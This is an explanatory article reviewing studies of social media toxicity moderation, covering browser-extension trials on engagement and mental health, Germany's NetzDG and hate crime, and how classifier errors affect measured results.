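*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 742 people in 2022 to install a browser extension. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity. The extension recorded participants' activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid posts and comments from about half of them, chosen at random, if the open classifier Detoxify gave the text a toxicity score above 0.3. The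 extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms served to these users, and the average toxicity score of what they saw fell by 73%.

People used the platforms slightly less when the extension hid toxic content. An index of time spent, content viewed, clicks and similar measures of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations (95% interval 0.034 to 0.074). Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and the number of adverts that Facebook offered them fell by 27%. The fall in the overall index is significant only at the 10% level under a more cautious calculation that treats each person's days as related. If the effect is real, a platform that earns money from adverts has a reason to leave some toxic content up.

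The volunteers also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media. A platform that measured its users' exposure only on its own site would therefore overstate how much it had protected them.

Participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no significant change on YouTube. These percentages are large because the starting scores were low. On Twitter, the average score fell by 0.019 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.031) from about 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. People may have written two fewer vicious posts in every hundred or softened all of their posts a little, and victims of abuse would notice the first change much more.

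A separate survey at the end found no significant effect on the volunteers' well-being, but only 384 people answered it.

### The effect on mental health

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, measured mental health directly and found the opposite of what most people would expect. The six-week trial covered Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, with one wave during the 2024 American election campaign and another in 2025. The extension hid text that Perspective scored above 0.33 for 60% of participants, hid a similar amount of content at random for another 20%, and hid nothing for the rest.

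The table compares people whose extension hid toxic content with everyone else. The intervals come from the published standard error and p-values.

| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic content | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression | +0.15 standard deviations | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Share with at least moderate symptoms | +12 percentage points | 5 to 19 |
| Loneliness | +0.34 standard deviations | 0.12 to 0.56 |
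| Seeing oneself as better than others | −0.19 standard deviations | −0.37 to −0.01 |

On the usual questionnaires, this amounts to 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 points on a 27-point depression scale. The researchers found no support for their idea that a cleaner feed might give people a kinder view of the world, for example by making discrimination seem less common.

They suggest that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. A friend's furious post about politics shows what the friend cares about and who else is joining in. The results by type of feed fit this explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from people they knew, and almost zero (0.01 standard deviations) for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised around topics. Hiding posts at random had no effect on symptoms, so the gaps in the feed were probably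 not the cause.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, because the others did not complete the six-week survey or use the platforms with the extension running. Dropout was similar in the two groups, but different kinds of people may have left each one. The loneliness figure is based on less data than the main result, because the researchers added those questions after the first wave's six-week survey. The effect on symptoms is also surprisingly large. The estimated harm from hiding about 8% of what people see on a desktop computer is greater than the benefit of giving up Facebook altogether for several weeks, which was 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in earlier experiments that the researchers cite.

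Even if the result is correct, it may not apply when a platform removes posts for everyone. The extension hid posts that the volunteers' friends could still see and discuss, which alone could make a volunteer feel left out. Most volunteers were also bystanders to most of the toxic posts that the extension hid, and the Twitter experiment suggests that people under attack may react differently.

### Offline violence

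Violence is the most serious harm and also the rarest, so a trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect an effect on it. Researchers have to study whole countries instead. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2017), Müller and Schwarz found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees in German municipalities with heavy social media use. They used the timing of Facebook and internet outages to test whether social media was a cause. If it was, moderation might reduce attacks.

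Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017, threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a report. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) estimates the law's effects on tweets and hate crime.

The researchers scored tweets containing the German word for "refugee" with Perspective. After the law, toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, relative to other users. That figure is probably too high. Some users were in that quarter only because they had written a few unusually nasty tweets before the law, and their average would have dropped without it. The researchers also compared followers of the far-right party AfD with other users, which avoids selecting people by their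 past scores. Toxicity among AfD followers fell by 5%.

Even that 5% may not mean that anyone wrote differently, because the researchers could collect only tweets that were still online. If ten of 100 tweets score 0.90 and the rest score 0.35, the average is 0.405. If Twitter then deletes four of the ten worst, the average falls to 0.384, a drop of 5%, even though nobody changed what they posted. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate probably combines removal with deterrence. The distinction hardly matters to people reading Twitter, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether moderation changes behaviour.

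To measure offline effects, the study compared 4,466 municipalities with different numbers of AfD Facebook followers per person. After the law, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% more for each standard deviation increase in followers per person. Trends in incidents had been similar across these municipalities before the law. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. This suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise without making people less hostile.

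A second method compared Germany with a weighted mixture of 21 other countries that had followed a similar path until then. It implies about 250 fewer hate crimes a year. This is the closest these studies come to counting injuries prevented, but the estimate is valid only if nothing else set Germany apart after 2017. Germany had just held a federal election, and refugee arrivals had slowed sharply. Controlling for AfD support and the number of refugees did not change the comparison between municipalities, but these controls cannot rule out every other cause.

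The law also changed much more than classifiers. It required reporting buttons and public reports, and platforms used human reviewers to handle many complaints. The result is evidence that stricter moderation can prevent violence, but it doesn't show how much violence a platform would prevent by raising its classifier's recall by five percentage points.

### How removal changes the discussion

Removing toxic posts can also change which subjects people discuss. If a forum has 1,000 posts about immigration and 1,000 about sport, and a classifier removes 300 immigration posts and 20 sport posts, immigration falls from 50% of the discussion to 42%. Some of the removed posts, though rude, will have made a point that other people wanted to read or answer.

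The evidence on how much this happens is mixed. After the NetzDG took effect, discussion of refugees and terrorism on German Twitter declined, while discussion of antisemitism, feminism and neo-Nazis grew. Changes in the news could explain part of that shift. In the 2022 browser trial, the extension significantly changed the share of only two of 26 topics, personal finance and films and television. But categories as broad as "law, government and politics" would not show whether one side of an argument had lost more posts than the other. In the mental health trial, when the extension hid a toxic political post that clearly favoured a party, it was usually the participant's own party.

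In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz suggest having language models soften hateful posts instead of removing them. This could preserve the subject and argument while dropping the abuse. It would work best for posts that make a political point and add an insult, but not for threats, which have no acceptable version. Publishing the rewrites under users' names would also create a new kind of harm when the model misunderstood what they meant. A platform could reduce that risk by suggesting the softer wording to users before they post.

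### When the classifier is wrong

Many of these studies use classifiers to measure outcomes, so classifier errors can distort the results. If the error rates stay the same throughout a study, they make real effects look smaller, just as they do with changes in prevalence. The problem is more serious when moderation changes the error rates. In the example below, the classifier has a false alarm rate of 2%.

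| | Posts that really violate | Recall | Posts the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moderation | 10% | 60% | 7.8% |
| After, if violations halve | 5% | 60% | 4.9% |
| After, if users only disguise them better | 10% | 30% | 4.8% |

A platform would see almost the same improvement in both cases, but in the second, users would face as much abuse as before. This is a concern for the Facebook study, which measures violations by counting Facebook's own interventions. A user who gets a warning has a reason to replace a threatening word with a code word. The results for other people in the thread are more reliable. Those people received no warning and saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so they had no reason to start disguising their comments, yet their violations also fell.

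Disguised wording is also unlikely to explain the result of the 2022 browser trial, since participants were not told what the extension was hiding. But Detoxify was used to select which English content to hide, and apparently also to score what participants wrote. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that it can overrate the toxicity of swear words. If the extension hid mostly swearing, participants may have sworn less because they saw less of it. Their Detoxify scores would then fall sharply even if they were just as hostile as before. Scoring their writing with a second classifier would help only if that classifier did not also overrate swearing.

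Using the same classifier to filter content and measure the results most obviously affects estimates of exposure. In the mental health trial, toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treatment group saw, a fall of more than 99%. Perspective produced both figures, so neither includes toxic posts it failed to recognise. If its recall was 60%, real exposure fell by about 60%.

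The trial measured symptoms with questionnaires, so Perspective could not distort them directly, but its scores determined which posts the extension hid. A threshold of 0.33 is meant to catch text that a third of people would call toxic, so up to two thirds might not. Perspective is also biased against some groups' ordinary speech, so some participants may have become lonelier because the extension hid harmless posts by their friends. The comparison with the random-hiding group cannot rule this out, because posts chosen at random would include fewer heated conversations between friends. A more accurate classifier might have had a smaller effect on loneliness, or none.

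Blind human labelling of a random sample of posts from both groups would help with these problems. In the Facebook study, it would show whether warned users had stopped making threats or had found new ways to word them.

### Testing a better classifier against a worse one

None of these experiments compared harm between people assigned a more accurate classifier and people assigned a less accurate one. The mental health trial came closest. For half of the treatment group, a second rule also hid posts portraying opponents as less than human, and this made no difference to symptoms. But both halves saw almost the same amount of toxic content (0.07% and 0.03% of what they saw, as measured by Perspective), so there was little difference to detect.

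Such an experiment would need many more people. If the 0.15 standard deviation effect is real, came from hiding 60% of toxic posts, and grows in proportion to the share hidden, raising recall from 60% to 80% would change symptoms by another 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 5,200 participants in the final analysis, almost eight times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting that change with the trial's methods.

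A large platform could find that many users within minutes. It would randomly assign whole discussions to the old or the new classifier, since the Facebook study shows that deleting one person's comment affects what others write. This would avoid the main ethical objection to randomised moderation, because every discussion would still have a classifier the company considers good enough to use. The platform could then compare how many people saw violations according to human labellers, how many reported abuse, and how the targets of that abuse were doing several weeks later.
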